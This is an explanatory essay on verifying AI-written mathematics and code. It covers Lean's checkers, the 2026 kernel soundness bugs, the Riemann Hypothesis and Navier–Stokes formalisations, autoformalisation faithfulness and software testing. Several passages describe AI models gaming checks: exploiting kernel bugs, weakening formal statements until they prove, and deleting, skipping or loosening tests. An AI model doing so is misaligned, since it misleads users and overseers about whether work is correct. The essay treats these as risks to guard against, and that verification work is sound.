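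Checking a large project also requires a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines written by its model Claude, he put the code in a sandbox on his own computer and soon ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the build succeeded. The check took little work compared with writing the proof, but it needed more memory than Buzzard's own computer had.

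Check marks can also be wrong. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, includes a screenshot of an absurdly short "proof" of the theorem with blue check marks beside it. The flaw that allowed this was in a low-level function for cutting pieces out of text, not in the kernel, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The company found it while testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6.

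Listing the axioms takes one more command and shows whether any supporting theorem uses `sorry` and whether the author has added any axioms. The user still has to trust the imported libraries, because their code helps build the environment in which the command runs.

*Replaying* the proof removes some of that dependence. A program run during compilation can insert a theorem into Lean's records without sending it through the kernel. Lean might also mishandle those records, for instance when processing several proofs in parallel. The tool lean4checker catches both problems by reading the compiled files and sending the stored proofs through the kernel again. It assumes that the compiled files have a valid structure, so a carefully corrupted file could still pass. If malicious code has taken over the machine during the build, no later check on that machine can be trusted.

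*Comparing the statement* guards against a proof of something else. Suppose that a project defines its own version of "prime number" and then proves an easy theorem about it under a famous name. The proof is valid, the axioms are standard and every replay succeeds. A tool called comparator, which Lean's developers built for a series of AI mathematics competitions, catches the substitution. The user writes a short "challenge" file that contains the statement, with `sorry` for its proof, and imports only trusted libraries. According to Reservoir's *Comparator* page, the tool then does the following:

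1. It builds the challenge and the submitted solution in a sandbox and exports each as plain data.
2. It checks that every definition used in the challenge's statement is the same in the solution.
3. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms that the user has permitted.
4. It replays the solution through Lean's kernel.

The user must not have compiled the submitted proof on that machine beforehand, since the proof's code could have altered the challenge file. It's therefore safer to start checking an untrusted proof with comparator on a clean machine than to begin with an ordinary build and move on to stricter checks. The command on the same page also needs to be copied in full, because part of it closes a known hole in the sandbox.

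When a challenge leaves a definition for the solution to fill in, comparator cannot check whether that definition is the kind of answer the user wanted. Suppose a user wants to know whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true, and asks for a statement X and a proof that the hypothesis holds exactly when X does. The user expects X to be "true" or "false", but a solution can define X as the Riemann Hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence trivially. Comparator will accept this solution, so its documentation requires a further check, possibly by a person, whenever the solution supplies part of the definition.

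Such tools can also reject correct proofs. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), where Lean users discuss the software, Jason Rute noted that all of them sometimes reject a proof over extremely minor differences in how a statement is written. Eric Wieser added that identical text in two files can produce different results inside Lean. A reported mismatch is therefore a reason to inspect the two statements before discarding the proof.

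Running independent checkers on the exported data protects against a bug in the kernel. The most established is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. With nanoda switched on, comparator's guarantee holds if either Lean's kernel or nanoda is correct. The user still has to trust Lean's logic, the comparator program, the sandbox and their own challenge file, and to assume that no single invalid proof can pass every checker in use.

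### The Riemann Hypothesis proof

This procedure was used on a proof that nobody could have checked by reading. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude's help. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the well-understood ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The function's zeros are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers.

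Alpöge's announcement was four pages long. The proof was 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He acknowledged that the proof used methods from outside his field that he didn't fully understand.

The statement was the easy part because Mathlib, Lean's shared library of human-reviewed mathematics, already defined it as `RiemannHypothesis`. Alpöge's main theorem was a proof of that statement. The project also proved four other theorems, including the corresponding result for a related family called Dirichlet L-functions.

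Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, began testing the code on the day of its release and posted results as they came in. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gave these interim results at 22:05 UTC on 20 November:

| Check | Result at that time |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors |
| List the axioms of the five theorems | Only the three standard ones |
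| Replay every module through Lean's kernel | All accepted |
| nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche on the exported proof | Accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| con-leche's comparison with the challenge file | All five statements match |
| lean4lean on the compiled modules | All accepted |
| comparator, from start to finish | Still running |
| Lean's kernel on the exported proof | Still running |

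A thread is a stream of work that a processor runs in parallel with others. Con-leche is a newer checker with its own proof of correctness, and lean4lean is a checker written in Lean. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte, which ruled out any tampering with the definition of the zeta function.

Five modules at first failed in lean4lean because their calculations exceeded its default step limit, and they passed once he raised it. The versions of con-leche and its companion con-ron supplied with Lean 4.36.0 *declined* the proof, neither accepting nor rejecting it, because they didn't support one of the types it used. A newer version of con-leche supported the type and accepted the proof.

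These interim results were worth checking further for two reasons. Sutherland had compiled the code with Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions in which Trail of Bits had produced false check marks. He had also run the checks with Claude Code, a programming agent from the company whose model had helped write the proof. Because he published his files, others could repeat the work without that version of Lean or Claude Code. They could download the exported proof, 7.7 gigabytes compressed and 61.6 unpacked, confirm from its digital fingerprint that it was the same file, and run a checker of their choice. The full comparator run needed about 100 gigabytes of memory, and con-leche needed about 50.

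The Lean and Mathlib communities gave their final verdict at 13:55 UTC the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, Lean's official kernel, con-ron and several checkers from outside contributors had accepted the exported proof. Comparator and con-leche had confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export file, so the result no longer depended on one person's computer. The communities declared "full confidence" in the proof and certified that it met all four of Buzzard's criteria.

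Finding the proof took far longer than checking it. Alpöge said he began serious work on 6 October, had the complete argument on 16 November, 41 days later, and produced more than 250,000 pages in his work with AI, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The nanoda run used at most 37 hours of processor time, counting each thread separately, and the con-leche run used about three and a half. These figures leave out compiling and exporting the code, which took much of the first day. The entire check, including the public statement, still took about a day. The Kepler referees had spent four years on a far shorter proof without reaching a firm verdict.

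Mathematicians outside the Lean community have been slower to formally approve the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had by then released a draft explanation of the proof's methods. These steps mostly concern whether people understand the argument, rather than whether it is correct. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything being wrong with the proof was approximately zero, according to Xataka.

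### The kernel bugs of 2026

Such confidence needs some defence, because four months earlier Lean's kernel had accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1 eventually leads every positive whole number to 1. Ramana Kumar published the disproof, which he had produced with AI assistance, on 25 July 2026. It contained no `sorry`, and a week-old version of nanoda also accepted it.

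The proof exploited a missing check in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types, which are types defined using lists or other containers of themselves. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows, and reported it as issue 14576. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour. De Moura explains, in an account that Tildes excerpted under the title *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, that nanoda had an unrelated bug instead, which its developers had fixed a week earlier. The false proof exploited both bugs. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

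This was one of several *soundness bugs*, flaws that let a checker accept a false statement, that Lean's developers fixed that summer. The release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) and *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) in the Lean Language Reference describe the most important ones:

| Fixed | Kind of flaw | How other checks fared |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Missing check for stray variables | Comparator was not affected |
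| 28 July | Missing check in nested types (issue 14576) | Comparator and lean4lean were affected; nanoda lacked this bug |
| 10 August | Error in recognising which types count as statements | Comparator was affected unless it also ran a checker such as nanoda |
| 14 September | Stored results that depended on the order of earlier queries | nanoda caught the exploits |
| 14 September | Skipped check on the boundary between proofs and data | nanoda accepted the false proof; lean4lean probably would not have |
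| 14 September | Overflow in a memory counter | Checkers that don't run on Lean's own runtime were not affected |

AI helped to find many of these bugs. Patrick Hulin found the first with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all three September bugs after testing Lean's kernel with the company's internal models. An AI model also helped to uncover seven bugs in Rocq, another proof assistant. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a commentary on the Collatz affair, notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

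Independent checkers would have stopped most of the false proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. This argument is strongest when the programmers have worked separately. Much of lean4lean's handling of inductive types was translated from the official code, so it inherited the July bug. The September flaw also affected nanoda, which shows that even separately written programs can share a mistake, much as language models from different companies do. It is therefore safer to use current versions and to prefer checkers that don't share code.

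These bugs pose very little danger to someone who makes an honest mistake in an ordinary proof. All three September flaws required deliberately constructed input, and Lean's normal front end would have caught the faulty term in the July exploit. The false acceptance rate for honest mistakes would therefore be practically zero. It is still unclear whether a model pushed to produce a proof might search for a bug in the proof assistant instead.

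Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, considered that concern theoretical. In *Riemann con leche*, he wrote on 3 December that he had not yet seen an agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless somebody had explicitly asked it to, only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky (Breitner, 2026). His position gives the remark some weight, but an exploit would also go unseen if nobody looked for it. In October OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. A month later, Buzzard observed that nobody had systematically run his recommended tests on many of them, although he had no reason to expect failures.

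### Checkers with their own proofs of correctness

Lean's developers responded to the bugs by adding checks to the kernel, simplifying its logic and encouraging people to write more checkers. By December, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs checkers on a shared set of tests, had 36 checkers. The tests include proofs that a checker should reject as well as ones it should accept, since a program that accepted everything would otherwise score perfectly. One checker, a Rust program called kiota that was written from scratch, checked all of Mathlib in 36.8 minutes with 6.3 gigabytes of memory, according to the Arena's page *Checker "kiota"*. It declined to check a large proof about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations of fluid flow.

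More checkers reduce the chance that a false proof passes all of them, but can't rule it out. Breitner wanted a checker mathematically proven never to accept a false statement. Mario Carneiro had been working towards one for years with lean4lean. His project had found and fixed one soundness bug by the time of the paper *Lean4Lean* (2024), but the theory behind the full proof was still unfinished in the summer of 2026.

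Breitner began on 30 July, two days after the report of the Collatz bug, by asking Claude for a checker that would justify each step as it went along. This was less ambitious than proving once and for all that the checker was correct. The program would interpret every Lean expression as a set and prove in ordinary set theory that each step preserved the expression's meaning. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but constructing and carrying the extra proofs made it too slow for practical use, and he abandoned it. One by-product survived, a tool that rebuilds Lean's complicated inductive types from a few basic ones, and it later caught the exploits of one of the September bugs.

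He then created con-leche, which was ready just in time for the Riemann Hypothesis. It has a proof of correctness for the checker as a whole, so it doesn't have to produce a new one at every step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, con-leche cannot accept a false proof if set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. This guarantee covers mistakes in the checker's design. It also addresses the worry that Lean's logic itself might be inconsistent, which running several checkers for the same logic could never settle.

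The guarantee still depends on the computer running the program as written. Users build con-leche with Lean's own tools, so they still have to trust Lean's compiler and its runtime, the supporting code that manages memory while a program runs. The September counter overflow was a fault in that runtime, and a proof about a checker's logic would not have prevented it. A Rust checker such as nanoda has no comparable proof of correctness but doesn't use Lean's runtime, so it makes sense to run both checkers.

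## Checking that the formal statement says what was meant

A proof assistant checks a proof against a *formal statement*, the theorem as written in Lean or a similar language. Models increasingly write these statements by *autoformalisation*, the translation of ordinary mathematical or technical prose into a formal language. Even a checker as carefully built as con-leche can't detect whether the translation kept the meaning, because its input doesn't include the prose.

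### Statements that are false, empty or too weak

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's post on Xena includes a Lean version that is equivalent to this one:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ¬ ∃ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n ∧ a^n + b^n = c^n
```

The second line means "there are no natural numbers a, b, c and n such that n is at least 3 and aⁿ + bⁿ equals cⁿ". This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The error is easy to miss, and Lean still compiles the statement. Requiring a, b and c to be greater than 0 fixes it.

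This mistake does little harm to someone who wants a proof. A false statement has none, so the project stalls until somebody finds the slip. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Here is a faulty translation, with a complete proof:

```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h₁ : n > 2) (h₂ : n % 2 = 2) :
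    ∃ p q : ℕ, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ p + q = n := by
  exfalso; omega
```

`n % 2` is the remainder when n is divided by 2. To say that n is even, the author should have written `n % 2 = 0`. The remainder is never 2, so no number satisfies the assumption h₂ and the theorem applies to nothing. Logicians call such a theorem *vacuously true*. The last line tells Lean to find a contradiction among the assumptions, and anything follows from a contradiction. The proof has no gaps and needs no unusual axioms. Comparator would accept it too if the user's challenge file contained the same mistake.

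A subtler fault comes from default values. Every function in Lean has to return something for every input, so its libraries supply an arbitrary value where a mathematician would call the result undefined. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give essentially this example. Let m be the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, and let r = 1/(m + 1). Then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. No such m exists, because every natural number is itself plus 0. But Lean's function `sInf`, which returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, returns 0 when the set is empty. The Lean version therefore sets m to 0 and r to 1, and proves the identity for a number that is undefined in the prose version.

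An error that makes a formal statement false prevents it from being proved, but one that weakens the statement makes it easier to prove. If a model keeps revising both the statement and the proof until Lean accepts them, any errors left in the statement are likely to be ones that weaken it.

### Whether the written proof is correct

A paper that comes with Lean code may lead readers to believe that the formal theorem has a valid proof, that it matches the theorem in the paper, and that the paper's written proof is correct. The kernel can check the first claim and a careful reader can check the second, but the written proof could still be wrong even if both are true.

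Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with the school-level theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A user gave GPT-6 Astra a written proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for the same argument in Lean. That factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 while the original expression gives 1. The model found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof of the right theorem. Anyone who took the Lean file as confirmation of the written argument would have accepted an incorrect argument.

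This outcome is to be expected, because the model revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts a proof of the fixed statement and uses the written proof only as a guide. If the written proof contains an error, the model can succeed only by departing from that proof.

Their main example is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, announced on 8 September 2026 with a 166-page manuscript and a Lean version. According to OpenAI's code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the Lean theorems establish that for every positive viscosity there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution lasts for all time. One theorem covers fluid filling all of space, where it rules out solutions whose energy stays bounded, and the other covers fluid in a repeating box. Bastounis and colleagues don't dispute those theorems, but they found that some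 intermediate steps in the manuscript differ from the Lean code.

One such step bounds the derivatives of a function N⁻¹F, up to order m, by the derivatives of F. The manuscript needs derivatives of F up to order m + 4, but the closest Lean theorem needs them up to order m + 5, so it is weaker. The gap comes from two ways of adding up the function's frequencies, which form a two-dimensional grid of points k. Inverting N can multiply the term for k by about 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to about |k|ᵐ. If F has m + 4 derivatives under control, its own terms shrink like (1 + |k|)^−(m+4), which leaves

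(1 + |k|)^(m + 1 − (m + 4)) = (1 + |k|)⁻³

With one more derivative the power is −4. Both sums are finite, because any power steeper than −2 gives a finite sum on a two-dimensional grid. The mismatch is real, but it gives no reason to think that the manuscript's bound is wrong.

The second example is an estimate of a pressure term. The manuscript bounds the term using one measure of the velocity's size. The Lean version also uses a measure of how sharply the velocity changes, and it reaches its bound by a different argument. Neither of these estimates appears in the final theorem, and the Lean proof of that theorem needs only the Lean versions.

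Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the manuscript contains an error, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. Deutschlandfunk Nova's German radio report *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* says that OpenAI has confirmed the mismatch and that the mismatch makes the solution neither right nor wrong. The dispute changes nothing for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative bound, because only the prose supports that bound.

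The prose is also hard to check. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct, but Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper "is not written for humans". Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He thinks mathematicians know a result only once they have studied it and convinced themselves.

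Even when a Lean statement matches the informal theorem exactly, there can still be doubt about whether that was the right theorem to prove, and comparing the two can't settle it. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reported that the Navier-Stokes proof seemed eligible for the million-dollar prize only through a "controversial loophole".

### OpenAI's 722 papers

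The same questions arose on a larger scale on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released its 722 mathematics papers. Proofs and Prompts notes OpenAI's statement that its models worked for an average of three hours on each result.

Buzzard's post on Xena gives two conflicting figures for the Lean code. One is the 45 per cent already mentioned, or about 325 papers, and the other is 290 theorems with code, or 40 per cent of 722. He also found that in around 38 of the 290 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. That leaves about 252 papers, or 35 per cent of the release, whose code states the main result, though those statements may not all be faithful.

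Paper 194, one of the 38, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960, without restrictions on dimension or on the kind of number system involved. The main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive, but it isn't the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed it was, only that the code went with the paper. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some translations were finished. A reader who saw "Lean code available" beside the title could easily have thought the code proved the conjecture.

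A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. A kernel easily catches this kind of mistake if the code covers the step where it occurs. But three retractions are weak evidence of how often the other papers are wrong, because most errors go unnoticed until somebody looks for them.

### How much a reviewer has to read

Buzzard's formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes two lines because Mathlib already defines everything in it. Mathlib also had the definitions needed to state the Riemann Hypothesis. Many statements need definitions that Mathlib lacks, so a reviewer has to read those too.

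Xena describes two cases. The first is a proposed addition to Google DeepMind's public collection of formal conjectures. It states the Hodge conjecture, a problem about the geometry of polynomial equations, and depends on more than 10,000 lines of new code. The second is the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of it. The formal statement is in an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti and imports over 250,000 lines from more than 900 files. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups, the 26 that belong to no regular family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

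He regards Axiom's proof as by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the library defined one sporadic group wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, so the claim that every finite simple group is on the list would be false and no valid proof of it could exist. This reasoning protects against a list that is too short but not one that is too long, because an extra entry only makes the claim easier to prove. A faulty definition of "simple" that let in too few groups would also make it easier. Someone with a few days to check those 5,600 lines should therefore look first for anything that makes the theorem weaker.

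### What the impossibility theorem covers

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful autoformalisation is "harder than any computational problem". Their argument extends the example of the number m that doesn't exist to a list of polynomial equations, each with a parameter n and several unknowns. For each equation, m is the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. A faithful translator must determine whether m exists, because it should refuse to translate a text about a number that doesn't.

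For equations with nine or more unknowns, no program can determine in every case whether such an m exists. The proof uses a theorem from the study of Hilbert's tenth problem, which converts any program into an equation that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program halts on input n. So m exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. Even a device that could answer every question about halting wouldn't be enough. A user could ask it about n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and would find m if there were one, but if the program halted on every input, the search would never end.

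The paper then adds more layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition of m, and each layer makes the question harder. The paper measures difficulty by how many nested limits a computation needs. The halting problem needs one limit. If we run the program for longer and longer, answering "no" until it stops and "yes" afterwards, the answer eventually settles, although nobody can tell when. No finite number of limits would be enough for a translator that handled all the layers. In the paper's slogan, "any computational problem" means any problem that a finite number of limits can solve.

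All of this concerns a translator that must answer correctly for every text in an infinite family. Reviewing a single statement is a much smaller task. In the example with sums of two numbers, a reviewer can quickly see that m doesn't exist. A translator can also decline to answer when it is unsure.

It can even translate the text without settling the question. Instead of calling `sInf`, the Lean version can assume that m is the least number of the required kind. Anyone who uses the theorem must then prove that such a number exists. If none does, the theorem is vacuous, but a reviewer can see the doubtful assumption. Undecidability also played no part in the Navier–Stokes mismatches, which arose because the Lean proof took a different route.

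Bastounis and colleagues' practical warning, that current systems often mistranslate and that other models don't reliably detect the errors, has better support. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations in about 500,000 lines. All the code compiled, and Meta relied mainly on AI models to check whether the translations were faithful. Lean users soon objected, in a discussion that Bastounis and colleagues quote. Jack McCarthy examined a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56 per cent of the target statements and couldn't find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and reported that the project had proved only what was already in Mathlib. These are individual readers' findings on parts of the collection.

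### Reviewing a statement

The best time to review a statement is before anyone tries to prove it. *LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026) proposes a workflow in which a model drafts each statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. A second model compares the draft with the source and either approves it or sends it back. The system then locks the approved statements so that the model writing the proofs can't weaken them to make them easier to prove. A person can review the statements instead, and should do so for an important theorem.

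The reviewer first reads the statement and every definition it depends on, including those in Mathlib. Common faults include a range that wrongly contains 0, "less than" where the prose has "at most", and "for every" and "there exists" in the wrong order. Default values need particular care because in Lean 1/0 equals 0, as does 2 − 3 in the natural numbers.

Learning to read formal statements need not take long. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check confidently that models had formalised his papers correctly, although he was probably the worst student on the course. But he had written the papers, so he knew exactly what each theorem should state. A user who asks a model for a theorem in an unfamiliar field doesn't have that knowledge and may need an expert's help.

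Definitions can look right and still be wrong, so it helps to prove simple consequences of them. In Lean, it should be possible to prove from a definition of "prime" that 2 is prime and that 1 and 9 are not, and from a definition of M₁₁, the smallest sporadic group, that the group has 7,920 elements. A model can write these proofs, since the kernel checks them and the reviewer only has to read the short statements.

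The reviewer can test the theorem itself on known cases. A program that tries small values of a, b and c in the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem finds the counterexample on its first attempt if it starts from 0. For a theorem with assumptions, the reviewer should also find at least one example that satisfies all of them together. The faulty Goldbach statement fails this check because neither 4 nor any other number satisfies h₂. If the reviewer can't think of an example, a model can look for a contradiction among the assumptions. Finding one shows that the statement is faulty, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it is sound.

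Another option is to have a second person or model translate the prose without seeing the first version, and then prove in Lean that the two versions are equivalent. Two translators can share a misreading, for the same reasons that a generator and a checker share errors. An equivalence proof also may not show that two theorem statements mean the same thing, because any two theorems that can be proved in Lean are both true and therefore equivalent, however different their subjects. Equivalence is much more informative for definitions, because a proof that two definitions of "simple group" pick out the same groups can't work by proving each one separately.

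### Translating the statement back into prose

The last method is to translate the formal statement back into ordinary language and compare the result with the user's request. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) splits this between two models. One describes the formal statement in English without seeing the request, and the other compares that description with the request without seeing the formal statement. In one case the user asked for a program that removes the first element of a list, but the formal statement described a list without its last element. The English description, "all elements except the last one", made the mistake obvious.

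Their experiment used 3,234 pairs of an English requirement and a formal version. The formal versions were theorem statements in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, or requirements in Dafny, a language for writing programs together with their specifications. The researchers made the faulty pairs by altering correct ones, for instance by changing a number or negating the statement. Because a judge could score well just by noticing signs of editing, the researchers also made 1,029 edits that leave the meaning unchanged, such as adding "and true".

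They compared the two-step method with a single call in which one model saw both texts and answered yes or no. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge throughout, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the descriptions. The scores average the percentage of faithful versions accepted and the percentage of faulty ones rejected, so a judge that always says "yes" gets 50:

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
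| Single call | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Single call with a list of harmless edits and common faults | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Back-translation, judge also sees the formal version | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| Back-translation | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Back-translation scored best in every language, partly because the first model could not see the request. When that model could see it, the judge caught 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the faulty versions, presumably because the description drifted towards what the user had wanted.

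Most of back-translation's improvement over the single call with the list came from fewer false rejections, and in Lean its false acceptance rate was higher. The single call accepted about 70 per cent of faithful Lean statements and 4.1 per cent of faulty ones, while back-translation accepted about 87 per cent and 11.6 per cent. If half of the submitted statements are faithful, about 94 per cent of those accepted by the single call are faithful, compared with 88 per cent for back-translation. A user who mainly wants to keep bad Lean statements out would do better with the single call, despite its lower score. In Dafny, back-translation made fewer errors of both kinds.

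The benefit also depends on the judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash already scored between 91.4 and 94.8 in a single call, and a version of back-translation in which it also saw the formal text came within a point of the single call with the list. Most of the faults were also simple, with negations making up 92 per cent of those in Isabelle and 83 per cent in Rocq. Amster and colleagues acknowledge that their set may be too easy to show clear differences between good methods. They also cite *Mathesis*, an earlier comparison on Lean statements that models had written and people had labelled. The direct judge did better there, scoring 0.85 against 0.65 on F1, which combines precision with the share of correct cases found. That test is closer to ordinary use because the models made the mistakes themselves, but it relied on an older model.

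English can also hide a difference that matters in the formal version. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) gives an example from software. An *assertion* is a condition that should hold at a certain point in a program. The one in the example requires that, after a Java method inserts an element into a list at a valid index, the list holds the new element at that index. A model wrote several formal versions. One excluded insertion at the end of the list, and its back-translation revealed this. Another crashed when the inserted element was `null`, Java's marker for a missing value, but its back-translation was that the element at the index "equals the inserted element", which matched the request and got full marks.

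Their tool, Monty, therefore runs each candidate on automatically generated inputs, which exposed the crash. It keeps the closest match among the candidates that passed and also the closest among those that failed, since the program itself may be faulty and a correct assertion would then fail. It then looks for a concrete input on which the two give different results and asks the user what should happen there. In this example the question is about inserting `null`, and a programmer can answer it without reading either formula.

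Liu and colleagues tested Monty on 541 assertions for 22 Java classes. With Qwen2.5-Coder, a fairly small model, the share of returned translations that were correct rose from 75 to 91.6 per cent on one set and from 64 to 85 per cent on another. A program that already had the right answer stood in for the user, so the figures apply to a user who never misjudges a case. Real users will sometimes be unsure what they wanted, but they at least have to decide when asked about one input.

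## Checking code by running tests

A programmer who tells Monty what should happen when someone inserts `null` has supplied both parts of a test, the input and the expected result. A computer can usually run a test in well under a second, so tests are a quick way to check model-written code, but it is easy to read too much into their results.

### What a passing test establishes

A passing test shows that the program gave the expected result for one input, on one machine, at one time. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3 × 10³⁸, and no test suite can try more than a tiny fraction of them. Testers assume that a program treats similar inputs alike, so one list of three names can represent most short lists. This assumption tends to fail in edge cases, such as an empty list, the last day of the month, or a value exactly on a limit. Programs that depend on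 the clock, the network or the order of parallel work can also pass a test and fail it an hour later.

A test needs an expected result to compare the output against, and the difficulty of obtaining one is called the *oracle problem*. A programmer can sort five numbers by hand to get the expected result, but can't work out in advance what a weather simulation should return. Programmers sometimes avoid the problem by running the program once, saving the output and treating it as the expected result from then on. Such a *snapshot test* detects later changes, but if the first output was wrong, the test will fail once the program is corrected.

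### Keeping the tests independent of the model

It is safest to write tests before the model writes code, since tests written afterwards tend to confirm whatever the code does, as in the experiment with buggy code. A model can still draft the tests from the specification, but the user should then read the expected results one by one, which is much quicker than reading the program.

Some tests and their results should stay hidden from the model. Visible tests are still useful because they specify details such as file formats and function names. But a program that passes every visible test and only 70 per cent of hidden tests of the same kind probably overfits the visible tests. Long projects keep needing new hidden tests, because a test is no longer hidden once its failure message is pasted into the conversation.

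The tests should run in a sandbox, as untrusted Lean files should, to protect the user's machine. Isolation also helps check correctness. A program that works only because of a file or library on the developer's computer will fail on a clean machine, and without network access, a program can't fetch an answer that it should compute. Running the suite several times can reveal results that vary from run to run.

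Before trusting a pass, the user should also check whether the model changed the test files. Version control systems such as Git list every changed file. A model may have deleted a test, marked it to be skipped or widened the margin of error it allows. The simplest safeguard is to restore the original test files and run those. The number of tests that ran should match the number in the suite, because many tools show skipped tests in the same colour as passed ones. If the task requires changes to the tests, someone should review those changes separately from the code.

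### Testing more than a few chosen inputs

Suppose the owner of a holiday flat wants a function that merges overlapping date ranges, to show when the flat is occupied. Each range includes its first and last day. The owner numbers the days from 1 January, and a model returns this Python function:

```
def merge(ranges):
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(ranges):
        if merged and start < merged[-1][1]:
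            merged[-1][1] = max(merged[-1][1], end)
        else:
            merged.append([start, end])
    return merged
```

The function sorts the ranges by starting day and goes through them in order. If a range starts before the last merged range ends, the function extends that merged range where necessary. Otherwise it begins a new one. The owner has written three tests, and the function passes them all:

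| Input | Expected result |
|---|---|
| 1–5 and 3–8 | 1–8 |
| 1–3 and 6–8 | 1–3 and 6–8 |
| 1–9 and 3–4 | 1–9 |

But given 1–5 and 5–9, the function returns both ranges unchanged, so day 5 appears twice. The `<` in the fourth line should be `<=`.

A *property-based test* generates many inputs and checks a general rule on each result. The rule here is that the output is sorted, disjoint and covers the same days as the input:

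```
def days(ranges):
    return {d for start, end in ranges
              for d in range(start, end + 1)}

def check(ranges):
    result = merge(ranges)
    assert all(start <= end for start, end in result)
    assert all(a[1] < b[0] for a, b in zip(result, result[1:]))
    assert days(result) == days(ranges)
```

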